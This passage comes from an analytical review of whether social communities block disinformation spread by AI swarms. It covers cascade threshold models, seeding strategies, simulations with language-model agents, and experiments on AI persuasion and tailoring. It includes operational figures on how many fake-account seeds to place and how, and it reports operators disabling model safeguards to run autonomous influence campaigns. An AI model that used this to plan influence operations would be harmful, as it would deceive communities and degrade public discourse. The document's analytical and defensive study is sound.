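| Stein and colleagues | Messages that arrived in each inbox | Decisions to share or discard | Indirectly, through instructions to share only what they believed | No |
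| Del Vicario and colleagues | No | Chains of shares on Facebook | No | Time from first share to last |
| Cinelli and colleagues | In simulations only | No | No | No |

The survey and the experiment can be compared directly only on exposure, which was higher in divided populations in both. Their results on belief are harder to reconcile. Pavlenko found no significant difference in attitudes to false statements, but in the experiment, where participants were supposed to share only what they believed, more people in divided populations shared falsehoods.

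But sharing was an imperfect measure of belief. Stein and colleagues had a separate group judge the messages without a network and paid some of them for accuracy. Unpaid participants shared 55.8% of the messages that suited their politics and 31.7% of those that did not, compared with 53.5% and 35.3% for paid participants. Payment narrowed the gap from 24 points to 18, so some people had been sharing what they liked instead of what they thought was true, but most of the bias remained. The experiment also used unfamiliar claims, whereas many Russians had probably made up their minds about whether COVID-19 existed before they took the survey.

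Only the Facebook study measured speed. About 40% of both science and conspiracy cascades ended within five hours, and only 18% of the conspiracy cascades lasted more than a day. Del Vicario and colleagues did not compare more and less divided networks, so these figures show how little time there is for a correction, but not whether communities allow more time.

None of these four studies used AI-generated content. The Facebook posts date from 2014 or earlier, the survey and the experiment took place in 2020, and researchers wrote the experiment's false messages by hand. Each of those messages entered the network through a single person on the side it suited, so people on the other side could see it only if it crossed from one half of the ring to the other. An operator who could start the same message on both sides would not need it to cross.

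## Can many entry points defeat containment?

AI makes it cheaper to start a falsehood in every community at once, but each community still needs enough seeds to set off its own cascade. If an operator has too few seeds for every community, spreading them evenly can fail to set off a cascade in any of them.

### Equal seeds in two communities

In the two-community model described earlier, Nematzadeh and colleagues put all the seeds in one community. The derivation here is this reference's own and changes their mean-field equation only by starting both communities with the same fraction of seeds, s.

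If both communities start with the same seeds and follow the same rule, the fractions that share, A and B, stay equal throughout. The chance that a randomly chosen neighbour is sharing is then

x = (1 − μ)A + μB = A

and the whole equation becomes

A = s + (1 − s)F(A)

Here F(A) is the chance that a person has enough sharing neighbours to meet the threshold when a fraction A of all neighbours are sharing. The mixing share μ drops out because a neighbour in the other community is exactly as likely to be sharing as one in the same community, so the number of ties between the communities doesn't matter. μ also cancels in the more careful approximation that Nematzadeh and colleagues use, and with any number of identical communities.

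The outcome now depends on whether s exceeds a critical fraction. If, as before, everyone has 20 ties and shares a story once eight neighbours have, that fraction is about 17.6%. When seeds make up 17% of each community, the story stalls at 19% of the population, but when they make up 18%, it reaches almost everyone, even if there are no bridges.

The same threshold applies to a story entering a community that has no seeds. If everyone in the other community is sharing the story, a fraction μ of each person's neighbours are certain to be sharing it, just as a fraction s would be in a community with seeds. The equation is the same, with μ in place of s, so the story enters only if μ is above 17.6%.

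The table shows the share of the whole population that ends up sharing under each approach.

| Seeds, as a share of everyone | All in one community, μ = 0.1 | All in one community, μ = 0.25 | Split equally, any μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| 14% | 50% | Nearly 100% | 14% |
| 18% | 50% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

An operator with seeds for 14% of the population does better by concentrating them in one community than by splitting them equally. At μ = 0.25, concentrated seeds reach everyone, while split seeds persuade almost nobody. With seeds for 18%, an equal split does at least as well at every level of community strength, and twice as well where communities are strong. A cheap enough supply of seeds therefore makes the boundary between communities irrelevant, but a somewhat cheaper supply may not.

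The true critical fraction is higher because the mean-field equation exaggerates spread. In the earlier simulations, seeding 20% of a community always failed, while seeding 26% could fill it, so the critical fraction lies between the two. In that population of 131,056, splitting seeds equally among the communities would require roughly 26,000 to 34,000 of them, with an average of 20 ties each. The number needed depends heavily on how reluctant people are to share. If they needed only five sharing neighbours instead of eight, the mean-field figure would fall from 17.6% to 6.3%.

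*Network Modularity Controls the Speed of Information Diffusion* varies how seeds making up 10% of the population are divided between two communities. Whenever a division allows a story to spread throughout both, it does so only within a limited range of μ. If the seeds are divided exactly equally, μ has no effect, so the story must fail to spread at every μ, because 10% was too few to spread it at μ = 1/2, where there are no borders and the seeds' location makes no difference.

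### Communities that differ

The cancellation requires the communities to be alike, and real communities are not. Suppose that people in one community need seven sharing neighbours before they share the story, people in the other need eight, and seeds make up 14% of each. At μ = 0.1, the story spreads throughout the first community, whose members then provide enough extra reinforcement for it to spread through the second. At μ = 1/2, the two kinds of people are thoroughly mixed and the story stalls. Community structure therefore helps the operator here, even with the same number of seeds in each community.

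An operator facing many communities can also save seeds by skipping some. In a large number of identical communities with a μ of 0.25 and evenly spread bridges, once about 71% of the communities are full, their bridges alone can tip the rest. Filling that many requires seeding about 14% of the population, compared with 17.6% for an equal split. This helps explain why Nematzadeh and colleagues found the largest cascades across 160 communities when some had moderately more seeds than others.

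The saving disappears when communities are strong. At μ = 0.1, even if everyone in every other community is sharing the falsehood, only a tenth of a person's neighbours are certain to be sharing it, which is below the critical fraction. The operator must then place enough seeds in each community separately. Strong communities no longer keep the falsehood out, but success in one doesn't reduce the number of seeds needed in the next.

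Real networks differ greatly in how many seeds they require. *Large Social Networks can be Targeted for Viral Marketing* (2012) uses an algorithm to look for small sets of seeds from which adoption would eventually spread to a whole network, with thresholds ranging from one neighbour to ten. The sets averaged less than 2% of the population in the most susceptible group of networks, 2–10% in the middle group and over 10% in the most resistant.

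Most of the resistant networks had both high modularity and many triangles of mutual friends, which together accounted for 87% of the variation in the number of seeds needed. Having many triangles offered less protection when community borders were weaker, as in two networks from a blogging site that were among the easiest to fill. These figures are for an operator who knows the entire network and can recruit exactly the right people. Somebody with a partial map would probably need more seeds.

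### A simulation in which scattered seeds did best

In the two-community model, concentrating a small number of seeds can be effective. Hołowacz and Bródka (2026), in *Beyond Individual Influence*, reach the opposite conclusion. They simulate 1,000 people who each belong to two networks, such as one for work and one for private life. Each network contains groups of 16 to 25 people, and in the most divided version 95% of ties are inside a group. Seeds make up 3%, 5% or 10% of the population, and everyone else starts undecided.

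Each time the model updates a person, it usually draws four of that person's neighbours at random from each network. The person adopts the opinion only if all eight draws agree. Sometimes the person instead changes at random, regardless of the neighbours, which can make somebody who had adopted the opinion undecided again.

Hołowacz and Bródka compare six ways of choosing seeds. Choosing cliques, sets of people who all know one another, did worst in every kind of network tested. Choosing people from the densely connected core also did badly in the divided networks, where it was sometimes no better than choosing at random. The best method without random changes was VoteRank, which picks influential people one at a time and marks down each pick's neighbours, so the seeds end up far apart.

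Hołowacz and Bródka call the failure of concentrated seeds the "Fortress Trap". The seeds agree with one another and may persuade their own group, but most of their ties lead back to people who already agree. Networks were most resistant when people belonged to the same groups at work and in private life. Bridges in the two networks then led to the same groups, so fewer new groups were within reach.

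VoteRank picks influential people as well as spreading them out, so the results don't show that scattering alone is enough. Picking the people with the most ties also worked reliably, and randomly chosen seeds did worse than VoteRank even though they are scattered too. An operator would therefore need to win over well-placed people in many groups, or place accounts that are just as well connected. VoteRank's advantage also shrank when a small amount of random change was added, and the methods that concentrated seeds improved because chance adoptions helped the opinion get out of its first groups.

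### Why the two models disagree

Community size explains much of the difference. When seeds fill one of two equal communities, half the population is sharing the story, and every bridge from the other community leads to someone who is sharing it. When they fill a group of 20 in a population of 1,000, only 2% are sharing it, and the group's few bridges are scattered among roughly 50 other groups. Concentrating seeds helps only when the community they fill is large enough, or has strong enough connections to particular neighbouring communities, to reinforce the story elsewhere.

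The rules for adoption also differ. Hołowacz and Bródka describe a person as needing four active neighbours, but their model can draw the same neighbour more than once. If half of a person's neighbours in each network have adopted the opinion, the chance that all eight draws pick adopters is (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 256, each time. The chance is about 1 in 10 if three-quarters have adopted it and 1 in 65,536 if one-quarter have. Under the two-community model's 40% threshold, the person with half would share at once and the person with one-quarter never would. People therefore adopt much more slowly in the newer model, but anyone with at least one adopting neighbour in each network can still adopt.

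Its requirement for agreement across two networks is another obstacle for an AI operation. A fake account in only one network cannot persuade anyone whose contacts in the other are all still undecided. If people check what they read online against what their colleagues or relatives think, entry points on a social platform may not be enough to defeat containment.

Wan and colleagues compared the two approaches in one model. They used as seeds either a person and some of that person's neighbours or the same number of people chosen at random. In clustered networks, random seeds did worse when people rarely shared after a single exposure, because the seeds could not reinforce one another. Random seeds did better when people shared more readily after one exposure, because the seeds reached more people who had not yet seen the story.

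Scattered accounts are best suited to spreading falsehoods that people pass on with one tap. A claim that people repeat only after hearing it from several trusted sources would require a group of accounts in each community.

### Fake accounts in a real follower network

Truong, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested scattered fake accounts on a more realistic network in *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics*, the published version of the work by Lou and colleagues discussed earlier. Their simulation used a network of about 10,000 real Twitter accounts that divide into two well-separated political clusters. They added about 500 fake accounts, or 5% of that total.

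Each user has a feed of the 15 most recent messages from accounts they follow. At each turn, an active user either writes something new or reshares a message from the feed. Users are more likely to reshare a message if it is appealing, recent and popular among the accounts they follow. The fake accounts post only worthless messages, and the researchers measure the average quality of the messages in real users' feeds.

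Besides infiltration and deception, the operator can now use flooding, which multiplies the exposure of the fake accounts' messages. The table shows how each tactic affects quality, as a percentage of its level without fake accounts. The infiltration figure is the chance that a given user follows a given fake account.

| Tactic | Infiltration | Remaining quality |
|---|---|---|
| Infiltration alone | 10% | Less than 50% |
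| Flooding, at 64 times normal exposure | 1% | Less than 70% |
| Deception, with every fake message at maximum appeal | 1% | About 70% |
| Flooding and deception together | 1% | Less than 70% |
| Infiltration with either flooding or deception | 10% | 40% |
| All three | 10% | 30% |

As in the earlier version of the study, infiltration did the most harm. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because Truong and colleagues tested flooding and deception only at 1% infiltration, a tenth of the highest level. Still, raising either one to its maximum did less damage than raising infiltration to 10% with ordinary messages.

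That level of infiltration would be hard to achieve. Each of the 500 fake accounts would need about 1,000 real followers, or half a million follows in total. The average user would follow about 50 fake accounts alongside 180 real ones. AI can write the messages for almost nothing, but in this model, as in the earlier calculation about fake neighbours, the damage comes mainly from persuading people to follow the accounts.

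When the researchers rearranged the ties to remove the political clusters but keep the hubs, quality did not change significantly. They attribute this to their assumption that users in both clusters were equally likely to follow the fake accounts, which resembles the equal split in the derivation above. But the model also uses simple contagion, so users could not have kept a message out of their community by waiting for more sources. The result supports the claim that evenly spread accounts make community borders irrelevant, but the model does not test that claim for people who need reinforcement.

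Borders did matter when the fake accounts concentrated on one political side. That side's feeds got worse, but the fake messages circulated and went stale there, and much of the rest of the network was spared. Average quality was therefore higher than when the same number of follows were spread at random. Targeting hubs also did less overall harm than random targeting, because the worthless messages crowded into the hubs' feeds and competed with one another for reshares.

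In this model, an operator who wants to reach everybody should therefore scatter accounts across groups, while one who wants to reach a single group loses nothing by concentrating on it. Average quality is also a poor measure of whether any one falsehood caught on, because a thousand different worthless messages could lower it as much as one that everybody saw.

### Simulations populated by language models

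In the models so far, people follow simple rules. Researchers have begun to replace those rules with language models that simulate users, partly because releasing a swarm on a real community as an experiment would be unethical.

Qiao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Simulation Framework for Disinformation Dissemination and Correction With Social Bots*, simulated six communities, each based on about 100 real X users interested in a subject such as politics or sport. Bots that spread disinformation made up 15% of each community, and bots that corrected it made up 5%. Each of six falsehoods started in the community closest to its subject. Within a community, the number of people spreading a falsehood usually peaked after about 24 steps, but most falsehoods took 60 to 72 steps to spread across the whole network.

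Qiao and colleagues plausibly infer that communities slow disinformation down, but they did not run the same falsehoods through a network without communities. The two times also measure different things, since one marks a peak and the other is how long the spread across the network took in a simulation that ended at step 72. Although the bots were present everywhere, each story began in one place, so the study did not fully test what happens when the same story starts in every community.

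*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) ran far larger simulations of influence campaigns, with up to 100,000 agents. Some agents play ordinary users and others play the operators who run the campaign. A hidden manager reviews the campaign's progress and guides the operators. The software compares each run with a matching one that has no operators. A post can affect a simulated user only after the user has come across it, which avoids the common mistake of treating the amount a campaign posts as its influence.

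Before the run, the researchers choose a rule that partly determines how far a post changes a user's views. Olejnik and colleagues state that the results do not estimate real-world persuasion. Their work shows that software can run and record a simulated campaign on this scale, and researchers can use it to compare tactics under stated assumptions. It can't show whether real communities would accept the accounts.

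In *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models* (Maurya, Shukla and colleagues, 2025), AI personas rewrite news articles one after another in chains of 30. Some personas distort the facts much more than others. But the simulation can't test containment, because it has no communities and every persona has to pass the article on, so every article reaches the end of its chain.

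A more basic problem is whether language models respond to falsehoods as people do. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (Choi, Young and Ferrara, 2026) tested this against three surveys of 1,571 people in the United States and South Korea, which asked whether people believed 13 false claims and would share them. The researchers gave language models each person's profile, including their attitudes and details of the people they talked to, and had the models answer in that person's place.

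The simulated answers had roughly the right overall distribution, but they were too strongly related to each other and to the profiles. The correlation between believing a claim and being willing to share it was 0.34 to 0.61 among real people and 0.74 to 0.96 in the simulated answers (1 would be a perfect match). Profiles explained 4% to 23% of the variation in real answers, compared with 58% to 87% in the simulated ones.

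The models also made little use of information about people's social networks. Removing it from the analysis made real answers noticeably harder to predict, but made almost no difference for the simulated answers. The main predictors of the simulated answers were attitudes such as trust in science.

This is a serious weakness in a simulation meant to test communities. If simulated users respond mostly to their own attitudes, the simulation could understate the influence of who they know and wrongly suggest that AI accounts get past community borders easily. The excessive regularity could have the opposite effect. Real communities contain unpredictable people who sometimes share after one exposure, and a simulation with too few of them would make community borders look stronger than they are. The models also barely distinguish believing a falsehood from sharing it, so they can't show whether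 a falsehood that spreads has convinced anyone.

The surveys did not test how people respond as more friends share a claim, so they don't measure the size of the error in a simulated cascade. Qiao and colleagues partly avoid this problem by using formulas to decide how exposure changes a user's resistance, but this means they wrote the network effect in themselves, much as in the older models. In the study by He and colleagues, only the larger swarm had a detectable effect. This fits the idea of a critical fraction but is weak evidence about where that fraction lies for humans.

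### Are AI swarms already operating?

*Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, New York Times, September 2026) reports that Iran, China and groups in Israel used hundreds of AI agents to open networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok. The agents then filled the accounts with false posts about politics and current events, with very little human involvement. This makes it harder to accept the conclusion of *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* that there is no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms operating at scale.

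The report relies on security researchers and unnamed US officials. The officials said it was one of the first times that agents running on Chinese open-source models had handled every stage of a campaign, from creating accounts to coordinating messages. The campaigns were crude, and in most cases the operators had turned off the safeguards that would normally stop a model from running one.

Both accounts can be right, because posting without supervision is not enough to make a set of agents a swarm. Frenkel and colleagues describe agents that can quickly create many entry points, the part of the threat that low cost affects most directly, but not agents that joined close-knit groups and won their members' trust. It is now hard to argue that autonomous campaigns do not yet exist, but there is still no good evidence that their agents can make up a large enough fraction of anyone's trusted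 contacts.

The cost of doing so is also unknown. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* cites experiments in which small models on ordinary computers cheaply wrote short political posts in the voices of assigned characters. It notes that this does not establish the cost of a complete campaign, which also needs local knowledge, an audience and accounts that survive moderation. The disclosed operations discussed earlier suggest that an audience is usually the hardest of these to get.

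Many communities are also partly out of reach. In 2025, an estimated 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet, compared with 74% worldwide, and a recent survey of 38 African countries found that radio was the most widely used source of news. A fake account can't befriend someone who is offline, but it may still reach them indirectly, because many of the journalists, politicians, teachers and religious leaders people listen to are online. If a radio presenter mistakes a set of fake accounts for public opinion and repeats their story, listeners hear it from a real person they already trust.

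### AI-written campaigns in the 2024 election

In *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, Grimme (2026) looked for smaller and less conspicuous operations. Classifying a single post can show whether a language model probably wrote it, but not whether it belongs to a campaign. Grimme therefore combined these classifications across users, periods and topics to find what he calls micro-campaigns, in which AI-written posts cluster together.

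Suppose 20 of 1,000 posts are AI-written, and a detector catches 18 of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the human posts. It flags 67 posts, and 49 of them are false alarms. If the false alarms are scattered at random while the 18 AI-written posts are about the same new topic and appear on the same afternoon, the campaign stands out even though most of the flags were wrong.

Grimme first tested the method by hiding posts written by a GPT model in streams of real ones, so he knew which posts it should find. The best detector was based on RoBERTa, an older language model that researchers often use to classify text. The method recovered clear patterns from the artificial campaigns. When Grimme applied it to data from the 2024 US presidential election, it indicated a growing amount of AI-written content, along with coordinated activity across users, periods and emerging topics.

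This is evidence that AI-written campaigning was under way two years before the agents the Times described, but not that autonomous swarms were, since a person using a chatbot to write posts for several accounts could leave the same traces. AI-written posts also aren't necessarily false. Volunteers for a legitimate campaign might use the same tool to write about the same debate on the same evening. Real election data also aren't labeled with the correct answers, so success with planted campaigns doesn't show how many of the patterns in the election data were genuine.

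Evidence of coordinated posting also doesn't establish whether the campaigns got past any community's borders. Researchers could map who followed whom before each campaign began, then check whether the campaign's accounts appeared in many communities at about the same time and what fraction of community members' contacts those accounts made up. If real users in those communities began sharing the story before it could have reached them across a bridge, the separate entry points would be the likely cause. If only the campaign's own accounts shared it, the operator would have placed seeds in many communities without starting a cascade in any of them.

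## Does tailoring content to a community lower its resistance?

Tailoring lowers a community's resistance if members become willing to share a story after fewer of their neighbours have shared it. Most experiments on AI persuasion instead measure whether a message changes the reader's mind, and tailoring usually adds little on that measure. It is less certain whether tailoring makes people more willing to share a story with their own group, but even a small effect would matter near the blocking limit.

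An operator can tailor a message to a person, using facts such as age, job and party; to a group's identity, so that the story seems to be about people like the reader; or to a group's language, including its slang and jokes. Researchers have mostly tested tailoring to a person, and even that was rare until recently. The literature review in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly used personalisation.

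### Messages written for one reader

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, ran an experiment with 8,587 Americans on four policy issues. Some participants read a 200-word argument that GPT-4 had written using between one and nine facts about them, such as their religion, occupation or party. Others read a generic argument or one tailored to someone with different characteristics. A control group read nothing.

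Compared with the control group, the correctly tailored arguments moved opinion by 4.83 percentage points, the generic ones by 6.20 and the wrongly tailored ones by 3.12. Overall, only the gap between generic and wrongly tailored arguments was statistically significant. But on two of the four issues, correctly tailored arguments did significantly worse than generic ones. Generic arguments for sanctions on China moved opinion by 11.9 points and tailored ones by 7.3.

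Messages based on nine facts about a reader worked no better than messages based on one. The one-fact messages are the closest this experiment came to tailoring for a group, since the model might be told only that the reader was, say, a Republican or a Catholic. No single characteristic gave better results than the others. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have relied on stereotypes. They had also told it not to mention the reader's characteristics, so it could not write openly as a fellow member of the group, the way an undercover account would.

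In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) got a similar result in two experiments, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on schoolteachers' political views with 1,819. GPT-4 sent a generic message, sent a tailored one, or held a six-turn conversation in one of two styles. All four approaches moved opinion by about 2.5 to 4 points. Tailoring had no clear advantage, although the experiments were large enough to detect differences of 2 points between approaches.

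A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), did find a benefit. In it, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and none of the three methods tested added more than one point. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.29 points to the effect of a basic prompt.

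Some results are more favourable to tailoring. In four studies of between 440 and 804 people, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, found that people rated a political advertisement as slightly more persuasive when its style matched their own openness to new experiences, although the effect narrowly missed statistical significance for versions rewritten by GPT-3. Simchon and colleagues estimate that replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match would win over about 2,500 more people in every 100,000. But they counted anyone who rated the advertisement above the middle of the scale as won over, and people can call an advertisement persuasive without changing their minds. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found that matched advertisements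 kept an advantage even when a pop-up warned people about the targeting.

The null results do not rule out larger gains from better models or methods, as Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agree in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*. The best estimate so far is that tailoring content to a person makes it very slightly more persuasive.

### Why AI can persuade without tailoring

Language models are nonetheless very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared frontier models with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The models moved opinions on British policy issues by 8.2 points more than ordinary members of the public. They beat the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 5.6 points, elite competitive debaters by 4.6 and professional canvassers by 5.9.

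The models' advantage seems to come from how much they can write. They wrote almost 300 words per reply with hardly any delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held a model to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than debaters who had trained against the AI. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Human persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, open questions or their partner's values were no more successful than those who relied on facts.

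A long list of claims works on most people, whichever groups they belong to. The models' advantage held on all ten issues and in 45 of the 49 subgroups the researchers examined. An operator may therefore not need to know much about a community, provided its members are willing to have the conversation. In two survey experiments with 19,145 participants, Chen, Kalla and Le also found that current models outperform standard campaign advertisements (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, 2026).

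Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This decline is a bigger obstacle to changing a community's beliefs than to starting a cascade, which may need people to stay convinced for only a day or two.

### Eight weeks of hints and one open argument

In those experiments, researchers paid people to sit through an argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested an AI that could try to persuade people only when an opportunity arose. They built a chatbot, recruited registered voters from three American states and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to different versions of the chatbot for eight weeks.

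One version was instructed to argue against the person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the conversation offered a natural opening. The others had no such instruction. At the end, some people who had used an ordinary version had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a yes-or-no vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, these effects are about 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point effect is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

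Lack of opportunity was part of the reason. The covert chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers had added features to steer people towards economic topics. When the chatbot did raise the subject, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open argument. People whose usual topics gave the chatbot more openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest openings, but their views changed no more. Users also rated the covert chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

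An undercover account in a parents' group would face a similar choice between waiting for rare openings and pushing its subject until people become suspicious. But it could also start a discussion itself and have other accounts agree with it. The chatbot acted alone and never claimed to be anyone's friend, so the 1-point result is not an estimate of what a swarm could do.

### Persuading people and getting them to share

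All these experiments exposed a reader directly to a persuader or a message and then asked for the reader's opinion in private. Sharing happens in front of an audience, so a person may keep quiet about a story they believe because friends would mock it, or share one they don't believe because friends would enjoy it. The threshold in the network models depends on those reactions, which none of the persuasion experiments varied.

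The closest evidence is about political action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models urge 14,779 British adults to support one of eight real petitions. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed with their name and email address by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

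The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first study, the two effects had almost no correlation (0.05). In the second study, giving people facts about the issue was the best of eight strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. An operator in a like-minded community may therefore have little need to convince anyone, because the members already agree and only need prompting to act.

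In a threshold model, this kind of direct persuasion adds seeds but doesn't change anyone else's threshold. In the earlier example, a cascade starts once seeds make up about 17.6% of a community. If an AI model could talk to every member, and its effect on sharing were as large as its effect on signing, it would turn between 12.8% and 19.7% of them into seeds, which might or might not be enough. If only one member in ten agreed to talk, fewer than 2% of the community would become seeds. The effect on sharing may also be smaller, because signing a petition in a paid survey is easier than posting a doubtful story where friends can see it.

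A few studies look at sharing. In a test without a network, Stein and colleagues found that unpaid participants were 24 percentage points more likely to share a message that suited their politics. That difference is far larger than any the persuasion experiments found for personalisation. The test compared different messages rather than versions of the same one, so it suggests that choosing a story the group already likes matters more than rewording a story to suit the group.

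*Digital Nudges Using Emotion Regulation to Reduce Online Disinformation Sharing* (2025) tested false posts aimed at particular groups, with about 200 participants per topic. Participants shared 8% of the posts aimed at men, 6% of those aimed at women and 4% of comparable false posts aimed at neither. When the topic was conflict between generations, they shared 21.2% of the posts aimed at younger people, 13% of those aimed at older people and 13% of the comparison posts. The targeted posts were also more emotional, so the differences could be due to anger as easily as to the posts' fit with the targeted group. The percentages appear to combine participants inside and outside that group, and the samples are small.

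Suspicion that AI made something can also affect sharing. In *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), people's stated willingness to share a video was about half a point lower on the study's scale when they believed AI had made it. Whether AI had actually made it hardly mattered. This could work against tailoring, because in the experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts, readers of correctly tailored messages were 3 percentage points more likely than readers of generic ones to think AI had written them. But Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes an experiment in which people were more willing to share arguments against their own position when they thought the arguments came from an AI. People may dislike being fooled by a video but find opposing arguments easier to accept from a machine than from an opponent.

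### What a gain in appeal does to the threshold

Since nobody has measured how far tailoring lowers q, the best available approach is to assume a gain in appeal and work out its effect. If tailoring multiplies a, the payoff from sharing in Easley and Kleinberg's formula q = b/(a + b), by a factor g, the new threshold is

q′ = b / (ga + b) = q / [q + g(1 − q)]

If the threshold q starts at 0.4, a 5% gain in appeal (g = 1.05) lowers it to 0.39, a 25% gain to 0.35, and a doubling to 0.25.

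Setting q′ equal to 1 − ρ, the point at which a cluster of density ρ stops blocking, gives the smallest gain that removes the protection:

g = ρq / [(1 − ρ)(1 − q)]

At q = 0.4, a cluster needs a density above 0.6 to block a story. The table shows how much more appealing a story must become before clusters of different densities are no longer guaranteed to block it.

| Density of the cluster | Gain in appeal needed |
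|---|---|
| 0.61 | 4% |
| 0.65 | 24% |
| 0.70 | 56% |
| 0.80 | 167% |
| 0.90 | 500% |

The 17-person network, where both clusters sat exactly at the limit after a modest rise in a, was an unusually fragile case.

The experiments suggest which rows in the table are achievable. If a story's appeal rises in proportion to its persuasiveness, a generous assumption given the petition results, personalisation would raise appeal by about 5%, because its 0.43 points are about 5% of the 8.34-point effect that Hackenburg and colleagues measured for a basic prompt in 2025. That gain would let the story into only those additional clusters with a density between 0.60 and 0.61. The prompt that called for facts and evidence was 27% more persuasive than the basic one, enough to let the story into clusters with a density of up to about 0.66. If tailoring to an identity could raise appeal as much as the political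 match raised sharing in the test by Stein and colleagues, from 31.7% to 55.8%, the gain would be 76% and the limit would rise to about 0.73. None of these gains would let the story into a group whose members have nine-tenths of their ties inside it.

A small gain in the story's appeal may have no effect, because people have whole numbers of neighbours. Somebody with 20 neighbours needs eight of them to share at q = 0.4, and still needs eight after a 10% gain. It takes a gain of about 24% to reduce that to seven. By the mean-field equation used earlier, this reduction would lower the seeds an operator must plant inside the community to start a cascade from 17.6% of its members to about 13.5%, or from 176 people to 135 in a community of 1,000. Doubling the story's appeal would lower the number of seeds to about 63. All these figures assume the same gain for every member.

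### AI-made immigration videos and Latino audiences

URL Media's *Is It Real?* (October 2026), written by Roberto Camacho for the news outlet palabra, describes AI-made videos that increasingly target Latino communities in the United States. Many show invented confrontations with agents of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports migrants. In one, with more than 8.5 million views, a New York policewoman tears off an agent's mask, and in another, with nearly 6 million, a Mexican woman strikes an agent. One account, under the name Mike Wayne, has posted thousands of such videos and drawn tens of millions of views. The German broadcaster DW also found that two TikTok videos supposedly showing ICE agents in a university classroom and at a school soccer match were fake.

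These videos are tailored to an identity and a shared fear. Their makers need no data about individual viewers and don't have to infiltrate a group to post them. For a family worried about deportation, a warning that agents are at the local school is worth passing on even if it may be wrong, because a relative could be seriously harmed if it is true and they stay silent. In the payoff formula, b is therefore small, so the threshold is low. This is a plausible reason to expect such tailoring to work better than adjusting a paragraph for someone's age and occupation, but there is no test of it in the reporting.

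URL Media attributes the problem of Spanish-language disinformation partly to weaker moderation and partly to heavy reliance on unverified digital sources. Neither necessarily changes how many friends a person needs to hear from before sharing a post. Weaker moderation leaves a post visible for longer, and a cascade could grow simply because the post has more time to collect sharers. Spanish-language falsehoods were also common before AI video was this good. During the 2024 presidential campaign, Reuters Institute's *AI, lies and conspiracy theories* described false stories in Spanish that attacked both parties, and predicted that voters would encounter more distorted versions of true stories than AI-made fakes.

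The view counts do not show who was watching. Millions of people outside Latino communities oppose ICE and might enjoy seeing an agent humiliated, and others might share the same video as proof that migrants are violent. It is also unclear whether the person who runs the Mike Wayne account means to deceive anyone for political ends. That person did not answer palabra's questions and may just want the views. To find out whether tailoring the videos lowers a community's resistance, researchers would need to compare a tailored version with a generic one among people who had seen the same number of friends share it.

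### When a good fit in one community is a bad fit in the next

Content fitted to one community may put others off. In the experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts, a message written for the wrong kind of person had about half the effect of a generic one. In both studies in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), wrongly personalised charity appeals also raised less than generic ones, while correctly personalised appeals raised more in only one. This may be partly because the human writers in that study addressed their own demographic group, which is easier than addressing several. If so, operations that hire local people could tailor content more successfully than a model working from a list of characteristics.

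The same formula shows how a bad fit could raise resistance outside a story's home community. If the story loses half its appeal there, a threshold of 0.4 at home becomes 0.57 outside, so a person with 20 neighbours needs 12 of them to share it instead of eight. The higher threshold is also above 1/2, Morris's upper limit for unlimited spread from a limited set of seeds. A tailored story could therefore fill its home community but fail to cross any bridge to another, even where a generic version would have crossed.

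An operator can avoid this by writing a separate version for each community, which AI makes easy. But each version's spread then does less to help the others spread. If a church group hears that a vaccine contains fetal tissue and a group of athletes hears that it damages the heart, a churchgoer whose athlete friend shares the heart story may not count it as a second source for the fetal tissue claim. When the versions are unrelated, an operator can no longer seed only some communities and rely on the ties between communities to spread the story to the rest, so each community needs its full number of seeds.

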